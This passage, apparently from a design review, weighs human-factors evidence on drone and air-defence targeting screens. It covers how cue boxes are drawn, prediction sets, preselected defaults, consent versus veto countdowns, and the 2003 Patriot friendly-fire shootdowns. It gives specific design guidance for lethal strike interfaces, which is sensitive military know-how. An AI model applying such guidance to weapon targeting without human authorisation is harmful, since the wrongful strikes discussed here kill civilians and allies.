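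Their records of what students looked at are more useful to a designer than the error rates. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid but still ordered the wrong repair. Students who missed the error went through the readings at the same pace as when the aid was right, while those who caught it spent longer on each one. Manzey and colleagues compare some of these cases to looking without seeing. A log showing that a drone pilot zoomed in on a box before pressing the button therefore proves only that the picture was on the screen.

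The aid did help on the other faults. Aided students ordered the correct repair on the first try in nearly all cases, compared with 91% for the unaided group. Students whose aid also carried out the actions took about 21 seconds to order the right repair, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups.

### Several boxes on one image

Unlike these studies, *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) asked people to find a target in pictures. In this US Air Force study, 12 people viewed radar images of a site in Florida where a Soviet-made Scud missile launcher stood near two other military vehicles. The Air Force had struggled with this kind of target in the 1991 Gulf War. The observers had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. They saw 180 images without marks, and the same 180 with four identical boxes on each, which an algorithm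 had placed on the spots it scored highest. Observers could switch the boxes off and click on anything, boxed or not.

On average, the boxes raised observers' confidence but did not change their accuracy or speed. Observers found the launcher in 79% of the images with or without boxes, in about 5.5 seconds either way, while their confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4. On the most cluttered ground, with scattered pines and scrub, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 and accuracy stayed about the same (63% without boxes, 62% with them).

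The average hides large differences, which appear once the images are sorted by what the boxes contained.

| Boxes on the image | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Scattered trees | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four boxes, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher and one other vehicle boxed | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| All three vehicles boxed | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

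Four false boxes seem to have done harm only where the launcher was hard to see. Observers who could see the launcher ignored the boxes, as one would hope with a set of equal candidates, but observers did not ignore the boxes among the trees.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the row without boxes averages all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers a different 60. An algorithm probably misses vehicles in images that are also harder for people, so part of the fall from 79% to 71% may come from the images rather than the boxes. The odd result on open ground, where observers did best when no vehicle had a box and worst when all three had one, shows how much the images differed. Observers also saw every image without boxes, so See and colleagues could have compared results for each set of 60 with and without them.

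Taken at face value, the numbers are close to the break-even point from the previous section. Boxes on the launcher added about 5 points on average, and boxes that missed it subtracted about 8, so the algorithm had to box the launcher in more than about 62% of images to help. It did so in 67%, and the resulting gain was small enough to disappear in rounding.

Putting four boxes on every image also guaranteed false ones, as there were only three vehicles. See and colleagues chose four because earlier experiments suggested that people would not tolerate more than four false boxes. In one of these, Jauer and colleagues (1986) found that observers designated the right target with a probability of 0.67 both without marks and with three false marks per image. The probability was 0.90 with one false mark and 0.93 with marks but no false ones. Fulkerson (1980) always boxed the true target and added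 one, four or eight false boxes. Only the version with one false box clearly beat having no boxes. Its advantage over four was too small to be significant, and some observers said they found too few false boxes disconcerting. The two studies suggest that equal boxes help when about one of them is false, and that the benefit is small or gone by three or four.

Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996), whose results See and colleagues report, came closest to comparing a single proposal with a few ranked ones on an image. People searched scenes of seven to ten silhouettes in which software had put black squares on the objects it classified as targets. Depending on the version, they could call up the known target that a marked object most resembled, that same match with a confidence rating, or the three closest matches in order. In every version, the software found 90% of the targets and wrongly marked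 either 10% or 40% of the other objects. People did best with the three ranked matches when the error rate was 10%, but worst with them when it was 40%, though still better than with no aid. Alternatives seem to help when most of the software's marks are correct, and to give people more to sort through when they are not.

There is also some evidence in favour of the single answer. In two experiments on identifying ships in infrared images, software suggested one of seven classes, and people could accept it or choose another. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) found that the suggestion improved identification even when it was right only half the time. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the task under time limits and found a clear gain only when the suggestion was right 70% or 90% of the time. A suggestion that is right half the time is still far better than a random guess among seven classes,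 which would be right 14% of the time, and people can combine it with what they see, provided that they can see something. Neither experiment, as See and colleagues describe them, reported separate results for images on which the suggestion was wrong, so the averages don't show how many commission errors people made.

### Prediction sets

Showing a fixed number of candidates is a crude rule, because some images have one plausible answer and others have five. A prediction set varies the number by including every label the software cannot rule out at an error rate the designer has chosen. Statisticians usually build these sets with conformal prediction, which works with any classifier that gives each label a score.

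The designer first sets aside a number n of labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on. For each of them the software calculates how badly the classifier did on the true label, for example as 1 minus the probability that it gave to that label. The designer picks an acceptable error rate α, say 10%, and sorts these n results from smallest to largest. The cut-off q is the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new picture the set contains every label whose own result is no larger than q. If the new picture comes from the same source as the labelled ones, then

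1 − α ≤ P(true label is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit also requires that no two results are tied. The lower limit holds however poor the classifier is. A poor classifier simply produces larger sets.

With 99 labelled pictures and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest result. If that is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A clear picture with truck at 0.94 and everything else below 0.04 gives the set "truck". A murky one with truck at 0.45, tank at 0.30, shed at 0.17 and bus at 0.08 gives "truck, tank, shed". An operator can tell from the size of the set how uncertain the classification is, without having to interpret a number.

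The guarantee holds only on average over all pictures. The sets could contain the true label 97% of the time for trucks in the open and 60% of the time for tanks under netting, and still average 90%. The guarantee fails when the pictures change, as they do when the enemy adopts new camouflage or snow falls. It also covers only the labels that the classifier knows. If the classifier has no separate label for civilian trucks, the set "truck" counts as correct for a farmer's truck. An object that the detector misses gets no set.

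Human trials of prediction sets have given mixed results, and all of them used everyday labelling tasks, not weapons. In a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui, Kumar and Vouitsis (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024) found that people labelled more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. This result supports letting the number of candidates vary, but it compares one kind of set with another.

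Zhang, Chatzimparmpas, Kamali and Hullman compared prediction sets with a single best guess in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), a large online experiment. On easy images, people with prediction sets did no better than people who saw only the top guess or a fixed number of guesses, and sometimes did worse. This makes sense because when the classifier is nearly always right, the extra labels mostly give people a chance to pick a wrong one. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those in the classifier's training data, especially when the sets were small.

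In a study by Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) with 2,751 participants, people who had to choose from within the set were more accurate than those who could overrule it. Copying this restriction on a targeting screen would be dangerous because, unlike a labelling task, which always has a right label, a strike decision may have no valid target among the candidates. Even in labelling, the restriction harms some people. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez showed in a later paper the same year that some who would have been right alone end up wrong when the set leaves out the true label.

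### Box, outline or dot

The shape of the mark seems to matter less than the number of marks and whether they are in the right place. *Augmented Reality for Infrastructure Inspection with Semi-autonomous Aerial Systems* (Van Dam, Krasner and Gabbard, 2020) compared shapes. In the study, 28 people wore a headset to inspect a virtual bridge as if from a drone, looking for targets that were faint, medium or easy to see. The software marked targets with a full box, only the corners of a box, or an outline that followed the target's shape, and in some trials it marked nothing. Of its results, 20% were false alarms and 20% were misses.

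People found more targets with a box or corners than without marks, and the difference between the outline and no marks fell just short of significance. The three shapes did not differ significantly, though a study with 28 participants could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result gives designers some freedom to choose on other grounds. Corners cover less of the picture, and an outline leaves the object's surroundings visible. Van Dam and colleagues also report that people trusted the outline significantly more than no mark, but they give a p-value of 0.30, so either the number is a misprint or the difference was not significant.

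Detectors also put boxes in slightly the wrong place. Engineers measure this error by dividing the area that the drawn and correct boxes share by the total area they cover. A perfect box scores 1, and many tests accept 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a share s of its width scores (1 − s)/(1 + s), so a score of 0.5 means a shift of a third of its width. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, De Witte (2023) had about 36 online participants in each condition count sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs.

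| Marks on the photograph | Average counting error | Average time | Trust, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 s | not measured |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 64 |
| Boxes shifted to a score of 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 63 |
| Accurate dots at the centre | 0.7 | 15.8 s | 58 |
| Shifted dots | 1.5 | 18.5 s | 64 |
| As many false boxes as right ones | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 29 |
| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 24 |

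Shifted boxes did not make people's counts less accurate, but people took about 13 seconds longer per photograph. Dots did better than boxes. De Witte suggests that overlapping boxes form new rectangles, which people count by mistake. A shifted dot also usually stays on the animal, because a shift of a third of the width does not move the centre outside it.

Someone counting fish can get the right total without knowing which fish each box marks, but on a targeting screen, which object a box marks may decide who gets hit. When two vehicles stand side by side, a box that has shifted by a third may lie partly on both, and the operator who accepts it may have a different vehicle in mind from the one the tracker follows. A dot would point at one of them but would not show the software's estimate of its size. The speed penalty also matters more to an interceptor pilot than to someone counting fish.

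### A colour that already says "hostile"

A box shows that the software has found something. A red box is likely to make the operator think the object is also an enemy, but a detector that only recognises trucks provides no evidence of that. So colour can turn a candidate into a proposed target without anyone deciding that it should.

The drone simulation in Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, part of the same Army-supported research, kept the two claims separate when participants worked without automated recognition. A possible target first appeared as a white square in a yellow circle. It became a red triangle for "enemy" or a yellow one for "unknown" only after the participant had zoomed in to inspect it and labelled it. If the accounts are right, the Azov screen follows a similar order, and its boxes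 turn red only when the operator approves the attack.

None of the experiments in this section changed only the colour of a mark and counted wrong acceptances, so the case for neutral colours rests on reasoning. It is still a cheap precaution. Red for enemy is a habit that soldiers bring with them from maps, where somebody has normally identified the unit before drawing it. A designer who wants to keep the colour code can reserve red for objects that a person has confirmed, or for those that another source, such as a radio intercept, has identified. (Shading a box by how confident the software is raises separate problems, which belong with confidence scores.)

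### Objects without a mark

A mark also affects what the operator does with the rest of the picture. Skitka's students often missed events that the aid did not flag, and a box that draws the eye to one spot could have a similar effect. The best evidence comes from experiments by Yeh and colleagues, described in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023). Soldiers looked for enemy targets with a cue that was right 85% of the time. It appeared either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset that pointed at the supposed target. The arrow helped more when it was right and did more harm when it pointed at something harmless. Soldiers with headset cues also detected fewer unmarked threats, including ones that mattered more than the marked target.

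Warden and colleagues then measured how hard it is to ignore such an arrow. Their participants, 56 psychology students, studied a picture of a small block model for five seconds and then looked for it among 48 similar models around a room. In some trials they had no help, and in others the headset showed an arrow, a small map with the target highlighted, or the picture of the target. The help was always right for half of the students and wrong in 17% of the trials for the others. In those trials it led to a lookalike, and the correct response was to report that the target was absent.

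| | Correct when the aid was right | Correct when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow to the target | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

Without help, students were right about 65% of the time. The map gave nearly the same results as the arrow. One sentence in the paper gives 57% for the picture, which appears to be the error rate. Students who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who followed it took 11.

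The arrow resembles a single marked object, but there are two reasons not to apply the 13% figure to targeting screens. First, the lookalike differed from the target in only two features, and students with an arrow had to compare it with a picture they remembered, while the others had the picture in front of them. Some of the gap may therefore come from memory. Showing the arrow together with the picture would separate the effect of the arrow from that of memory. A targeting screen could easily do the same by showing a reference image of the vehicle type beside the marked object. Second, each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind, so the estimate is rough.

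Marks do not always narrow attention. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants handled a drone, a ground robot and radio messages at once, and also had to notice when a unit on a separate map moved. They noticed more of these changes when software recognised the drone's targets for them, and did best when the software took over only after they had started to miss changes. The software probably freed time for the map. In the soldier studies, the cue competed for attention with unmarked threats in the same scene. Both effects can occur on one screen, so a pilot with a box round a truck may have more time for the radio but still overlook the bus behind the truck.

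People also counted the fish in de Witte's photographs better with half of the boxes missing than with no boxes at all. Their trust collapsed because they could plainly see unmarked fish. An operator can't see the truck under the netting, so its missing box wouldn't lower trust, and the operator would lack the warning that protected de Witte's participants in the very case where it is most needed.

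### Choosing a display

If an operator inspects k equal boxes in no particular order and one of them is right, finding it takes (k + 1)/2 inspections on average, while refusing them all takes k. With four boxes, that means an average of 2.5 inspections to accept and four to refuse, whereas a single box needs one inspection either way. A crowded screen therefore makes refusal slower than acceptance, when a pilot under pressure needs refusal to be faster.

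The inspections may be short. From an earlier experiment with the block models, Warden and colleagues estimate that it takes about 0.3 seconds to rule out each object that is not the target and 4.6 seconds to confirm the target and respond. A real vehicle seen through a poor video link would take longer to rule out. In the radar images, the four boxes added about a second on open ground, where observers needed no help (4.3 seconds against 3.2), and saved nearly a second among scattered trees (7.6 against 8.4). Marks that only repeat what the operator can already see slow the operator down, so it makes sense to let the operator switch them off, as See and colleagues did.

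When the operator can examine each object on the screen and has some seconds to do so, the evidence favours a small number of equal, neutrally coloured marks over one highlighted object. The detector has to be good enough to keep false marks to about one per image, and the number of marks should depend on what the image contains, not on a fixed quota. The main support comes from Rovira's plain list and the older studies of identification and icing, but none of this work used boxes on video. Ranking the candidates would remove much of the protection. If the list can't be kept short without a ranking, the designer should treat the top-ranked candidate as a single proposal when testing the screen.

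When an interceptor is closing on an attack drone at night, the operator may have no time to compare several marked objects. Marking only one is then defensible if wrong proposals are rare and something other than the video, such as radar or a closed airspace, already limits what the object can be. It is much harder to defend over a road that civilians use. Drawing identical boxes around several objects would not solve that problem, because when each object is only a few grey pixels, the operator has no better grounds for choosing among four boxes than for accepting one.

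## Preselected defaults, consent and veto

The operator still has to select a box that stands out. A designer can remove that step by setting a default, a choice that takes effect on the operator's next press or with no press at all. Defaults on a targeting screen can work in three ways, which a tester has to distinguish because they fail differently.

| Default | What the software has already done | What happens if the operator does nothing |
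|---|---|---|
| Preselection | Put the cursor on one box, so that one press confirms it | No strike |
| Carry-over | Kept an earlier choice, such as a target, a vehicle type or an operating mode | The earlier choice stands, even if the reason for it has gone |
| Veto | Started a countdown to the strike | The strike goes ahead |

The LITAVR interceptor uses preselection, in which the software highlights a target and the pilot presses one button. It is harder to notice when an approval carries over from one target to another. Suppose an operator accepts a truck in a convoy, the truck passes under trees, and the tracker resumes on a different truck that comes out. The approval then applies to a vehicle the operator never looked at.

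### Why people follow defaults

Changing a default takes effort. If accepting the highlighted box takes one press and refusing it means opening a menu, a pilot with three seconds left will tend to accept. People also treat a default as advice, because they assume somebody had a reason for setting it. On a targeting screen they are often right, since the highlighted box usually has the highest score.

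People tend to feel less responsible for harm they allow by doing nothing than for harm they cause by acting. This weakens a veto as a safeguard, because the operator must act to stop a strike but can let it happen by doing nothing. An operator who stops a valid strike may also have to explain why, while one who lets the countdown run is unlikely to be questioned. Equal buttons can remove the difference in effort, but not the differences in felt responsibility and in the need to explain.

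Most measurements of default effects come from consumer and policy choices. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. About 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with nothing preset. Comparison with the last group showed that the opt-in default lowered agreement much more than the opt-out default raised it. A test of an operator's screen needs a version with no default to make the same comparison.

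Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 such experiments in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019) and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Roughly, if half of people pick an option when it is not the default, about three quarters pick it when it is. That figure is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected a larger meta-analysis of "nudges" of all kinds for this bias, the average fell from 0.43 to 0.04, enough to move 50% to about 52%. Their correction was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults, and the effects varied a great deal between experiments, so no single corrected number can safely be applied to a weapon.

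Decisions about organ donation or a pension plan also differ from an operator's. They have no answer that an experimenter can mark wrong, and people usually make them once and without hurry. An operator judges many proposals, each right or wrong, and can sometimes see which it is. A default should therefore have a large effect only when the picture is unclear, much as the four boxes on See's radar images did harm only where the launcher was hard to find. Consumer research explains why a preset option attracts people, but the automation experiments are a better guide to how many wrong proposals operators will accept.

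### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Writers on automation often use the US Army's Patriot air-defence system to show what goes wrong with a veto. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Cummings writes that the system acted unless its operators stopped it within about ten seconds. The official reports differ from this account, at least for the first aircraft.

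That aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent an identification signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They launched, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator.

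Less is public about the second aircraft. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots brought down Lieutenant Nathan White's US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the software had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The anti-radiation classification fits the Tornado, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile.

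The one-minute and ten-second figures may describe different modes. Patriot can fire automatically unless someone halts it, or, in semi-automatic mode, pick out the threats and leave a person to engage them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, but they do not specify which incidents. The ministry's account of the Tornado fits this description, because the Patriot crew launched the missile and could have delayed. If so, the crew consented to a wrong proposal, and the case is poor evidence about vetoes.

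### Default, misclassification or doctrine

The RAF inquiry's eight contributory factors do not include the screen layout or the way the crew confirmed a launch. One can estimate their weight by changing one thing at a time and asking whether the crew would still have fired.

Better classification would probably have prevented the launch. The Ministry of Defence says that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and that the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. A reply from the Tornado's encrypted identification system would also have prevented the classification. The inquiry concluded that this system had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the airmen didn't know about. The battery couldn't try the simpler,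 unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used because nobody had loaded it.

The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and never saw the wider air picture. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators similarly concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement when it fired.

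Replacing a veto with consent would have changed little if the crew already had to consent. A larger "refuse" button wouldn't have helped either, because the rules allowed them to fire and nothing on the screen gave them a reason not to. Their training still set a default, which was to fire at a track with that symbol unless they learned of a reason not to. They lacked the equipment that might have provided one.

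The Defense Science Board criticised the displays, the software and the largely automatic way of operating as a poor match for the conditions. Its strongest evidence is that the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If, to use an invented figure, the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms beside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. At one mistake in about 4,600 sorties, half would be false. A classifier can be right about almost every aircraft and still give its crew proposals that are wrong a third or half of the time, because so few of the objects it classifies are enemies.

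The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training, though this was expert judgement that the task force did not test. In *The Human Side of Automation*, an Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) also blame track misclassification for the friendly-fire engagements. But they point out that Patriot succeeded against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while firing automatically under an operator's watch, and they argue that threats now approach too fast for people to manage without such help. An automatic mode that suits a volley of missiles does not suit airspace full of friendly aircraft, and a crew that keeps the mode when the situation changes has followed a carry-over default.

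### How the Army and the Navy set the default

The Navy's Aegis system has much the same modes as Patriot. Sailors can identify every track by hand, have the system identify threats and notify them to engage, or let it fire unless someone halts it. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used these modes. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said Patriot training consisted of rote drills with little practice in judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty.

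Navy practice might not have saved the Tornado, because a sailor with one minute and a silent aircraft might have made the same decision as the Patriot crew. The same manual advises crews to get as many air units as possible onto a contact that does not reply, but requires them to assume that it is an enemy if time is short.

The Navy's approach has also failed. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against the automation, though the crew may have misread the display under stress without distrusting it. The accident shows that keeping people in charge of identification does not prevent misidentification.

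The comparison shows that two organisations can give nearly the same equipment different defaults, so anyone evaluating a screen needs the unit's standing orders as well as the software's settings. There were too few accidents, and the threats differed too much, to tell which service had the better policy.

### One operator and four drones

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested a veto in a simulated strike mission. Each of the 12 participants, nine of them reserve-officer cadets or active-duty officers, supervised four drones with orders to destroy a list of targets within set times. Three people used each of four screens, and everyone flew one 30-minute session with seven unexpected changes of plan and another with 13.

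| Screen | What it showed | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A text table of targets and deadlines | The operator |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and delays suggested | The operator |
| Super active | The timeline | The software, unless the operator vetoed |

On the super-active screen, a box with a countdown appeared up to 30 seconds before the software armed or fired a weapon. Each session started with 19 targets, so an operator whose drones reached all of them would have had 38 boxes to judge in 30 minutes, about one every 47 seconds, while also re-planning routes and answering messages.

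The study by Mitchell and colleagues is not a clean comparison of consent and veto, though other writers sometimes describe it as one. Mitchell and colleagues left out consent, level 5 of the automation scale, because they thought it too similar to the levels on either side. On the first three screens, operators did more than consent to a proposal, since they had to start the action themselves by pressing "arm" and then "fire" for each target, within about 30 seconds in all. The fairest comparison is between the passive and super-active screens, which used the same timeline and differed mainly in who fired.

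Operators using the veto screen had the highest average scores, though the gap was statistically clear only against the active screen, and only in the busier session. Their drones also spent less time waiting for attention. Compared with the passive screen alone, the veto screen clearly reduced the time drones waited while the operator planned or entered a command (p = .004), but the reduction in total waiting time could be due to chance (p = .078). Most of the waiting in the experiment happened because operators didn't notice that a drone needed attention, and a drone that fires by itself needs attention less often.

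The veto group also scored higher for understanding the current situation, but part of this advantage came from how understanding was measured. Observers rated each operator partly by how long drones waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. A drone that arms and fires automatically has much less opportunity to wait, however little the operator understands. Cummings and Mitchell's published paper, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, gives the same p-values but attributes the scores to questions that participants answered in a chat window. Mitchell and colleagues say they dropped those answers because they did not agree with the observers' ratings. The result is not reliable enough to use until someone settles which measure it came from.

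### Strikes on cancelled targets

The most important errors in the experiment were strikes on targets that commanders had cancelled. A red message in the chat window announced each cancellation, with a sound, but the target stayed on the drone's route until the operator removed it, which is a carry-over default. On three of the screens, an operator who missed the message still had to press "fire" before the drone would strike. On the veto screen, the drone would strike the cancelled target when the countdown ended, with no further action by anyone.

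Participants struck seven cancelled targets in the busier session and one in the quieter one. Each person nominally had three opportunities to do so in the busier session and two in the quieter one, so the rates were about 19% and 4%. The sessions differed significantly (p = .034), but the four screens did not (p = .878).

Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless see evidence of automation bias in the veto group, which hit more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups. They suggest that these operators were content to let the computer fire without checking it against the updated orders. This may be true, but the manual group also hit more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups, and complacency about automatic firing cannot explain their errors because they fired every weapon themselves.

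Missed messages could explain both. Cancellations arrived in the chat window, and Mitchell and colleagues found that the manual and veto groups were the slowest to answer questions there. The manual group had a table of figures to work through, and the researchers think the veto group had to make an effort to keep up with the software. If missed messages were the cause, the remedy is to send cancellations to the firing software as well, so that it removes the target and tells the operator. Three people per screen are too few to decide between the explanations.

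Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may not be acceptable for releasing weapons, even though overall performance was better with it, and that it suits tasks such as reconnaissance better. Their caution is sensible because of the harm a wrong strike does, but the error counts do not show that the veto caused more errors.

Cummings and Mitchell also report two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones. In the first, operators who approved each of the software's actions performed better and knew more about the situation than operators with manual control or a veto. The second found no such difference. Cummings and Mitchell contrast these findings with the poor results of their own active screen, which they consider the closest of their designs to consent and which did worst. But that screen mainly suggested delays to the schedule, and its users became absorbed in requesting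 them, so its results are little evidence about the effect of asking an operator to approve a strike.

### Approving each release

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) came closer to isolating the effect of the final press. In a flight simulator, twelve pilots had to follow a path, correct warning lights and gauges, and attack ground targets. In one version, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. In another, the computer did everything, and the pilot only watched and afterwards reported how many targets it had destroyed correctly.

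Pilots who released the weapon themselves responded faster to the lights and gauges than pilots who only watched, even though releasing it gave them more to do. Hancock had predicted that watching would be more demanding, because the pilot remains responsible for a weapon without controlling it. He concludes that pilots should keep the final release. The finding counts against the idea that removing a press always frees attention. But the watching pilots had no veto, so the experiment does not show how a veto would have affected their other tasks.

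It also provides little evidence about wrong proposals. In each automated session the computer chose the wrong weapon once, for the last of six targets, so each pilot had only one chance to catch an error before release. The error was also in the choice of weapon, whereas the mistake that matters most on a drone operator's screen is a wrong target.

### What time pressure changes

A veto is most attractive when operators are short of time, which is also when they are most likely to rely on the software. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues measured this reliance in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, using a task of matching missiles to missions. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students, who could match by hand or ask the computer for a complete plan. The computer's plan always obeyed the fixed rules, such as those on warhead type, but was usually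 not the best available.

Each person had five minutes. In one of the two scenarios, a new order arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities. The odds of asking the computer for help were twice as high in that scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and the quality of the final plans did not change measurably. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that either the pressure was too mild to harm the plans or the extra help made up for it.

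Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer after the new order but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused it throughout because they disliked an algorithm that they had not learned and that the experimenters described as imperfect. The participant with the best result under pressure accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then changed one pair of assignments. Time pressure can therefore increase reliance on average while making some people forget to use the computer.

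This software acted only when asked, so the experiment did not compare consent with veto, or a preset plan with an empty one. The software's plans also never broke a fixed rule, so the experiment could not show whether hurried people accept more proposals they should refuse. A targeting version would need some wrong proposals and a deadline short enough that some participants miss it.

### When a veto is worth its risk

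The difference between consent and veto lies in the proposals that the operator does not answer in time. Suppose that this happens for a share m of proposals, that a share p of them are right, and that the operator judges all the others equally well under either rule. Under consent, the unanswered proposals lapse. Under veto, they all go ahead, which adds m × p right strikes and m × (1 − p) wrong ones. If a right strike is worth V and a wrong one costs C, the veto is better when

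m × p × V > m × (1 − p) × C, or C / V < p / (1 − p)

The share m of proposals left unanswered cancels out, so a busier operator makes the choice between consent and veto matter more but does not change which is better. If 90% of the unanswered proposals are right, veto is better only if the harm from a wrong strike is less than nine times the value of a right one. At 99%, the limit is 99 times.

In practice, two things can strengthen the case for consent. Operators may answer fewer proposals once they know that the software will act anyway. And p has to be the share for the unanswered proposals, which may be lower than the detector's average, because when an operator is overwhelmed, the scene is often crowded and the detector struggles too. p can fall far when real targets are rare, as Patriot's 41,000 friendly sorties show.

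The formula supports a veto for a ship or a base under missile attack, where nearly everything that approaches fast is hostile and an unanswered threat may kill many people. It gives little support for a veto on a road with mixed traffic, where a wrong strike may kill a family and another drone can find a missed truck later. For most uses between these extremes, nobody has measured p for the unanswered cases, so consent is the safer choice until someone does.

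### Settings for a designer

The screen should start with nothing selected. This adds one action, but the previous section's experiments suggest that singling out one option leads to more wrong acceptances than presenting the options as equals. Even if all the boxes are the same colour, a box is still a proposal if the cursor starts on it because it is first or jumps to it because it is nearest. For the same reason, a button that steps through the boxes should follow their position on the screen, not their score. Where there is time for only one press, as with an interceptor, preselection may be unavoidable, and a tester should then count the wrong acceptances directly.

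Refusing should take no more effort than accepting, with a button of the same size that is equally close to the operator's thumb. The refusal also has to last. A detector looks at every frame afresh, so a box that the operator has dismissed can come back a moment later as a new proposal. If an operator has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a proposal each time it appears, and each time is independent, ten appearances raise the chance to about 40%. The software should keep a refused object refused until the operator reopens it. A separate "not sure" button would let operators put off a decision without teaching the record that the object is harmless. (Making acceptance itself slower is a different remedy, which belongs with the steps an operator takes before confirming.)

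When time runs out, the proposal should lapse unless the designer can show that the formula favours a veto. In the simulation by Mitchell and colleagues, a drone whose operator did not give the order to fire simply circled over the target. This caused delays, and one overloaded operator left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, but a circling drone hit nothing by mistake. If the designer chooses a veto, the countdown should begin only once the operator can see the box, and it should stop when the software's classification changes. The designer should also limit overlapping countdowns, because a person can't judge two proposals at once.

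Under consent, the weapon does nothing if the link to the operator drops before approval. Under veto, it attacks when the countdown ends unless it receives an objection, even if the operator sent one that never arrived. Jamming the link therefore leaves the weapon unsupervised. To prevent this, the software should cancel the countdown whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from the operator's console.

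After approval the choice is harder, because the tracker on many drones is meant to finish the attack without a link. Cancelling every strike when the signal fails would give up that advantage. A narrower rule keeps most of it. The drone may continue towards the object the operator approved, but if it loses that object while the link is down, it should break off instead of switching to a similar vehicle. The designer also has to decide how long an approval stays valid and how far from the original position it applies, and the operator should see both limits before approving.

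## Showing a confidence score

An operator who has to approve each strike needs a way to tell which proposed targets deserve a closer look. The detector already gives each one a confidence score, which the screen could display. Whether this helps depends on how reliable the score is where the drone is flying and how operators respond to it.

### What the score measures

A detector calculates the score from how closely the contents of a box match what it learned about a class of object from its training pictures. Engineers use scores to sort boxes and to drop those below a threshold. Both uses depend only on which score is higher. If a developer halved every score and the threshold, the same boxes would appear in the same order. So a detector can sort well even if boxes scored 0.9 are right only seven times in ten. Scores are calibrated if boxes scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, boxes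 scored 0.6 are right six times in ten, and so on.

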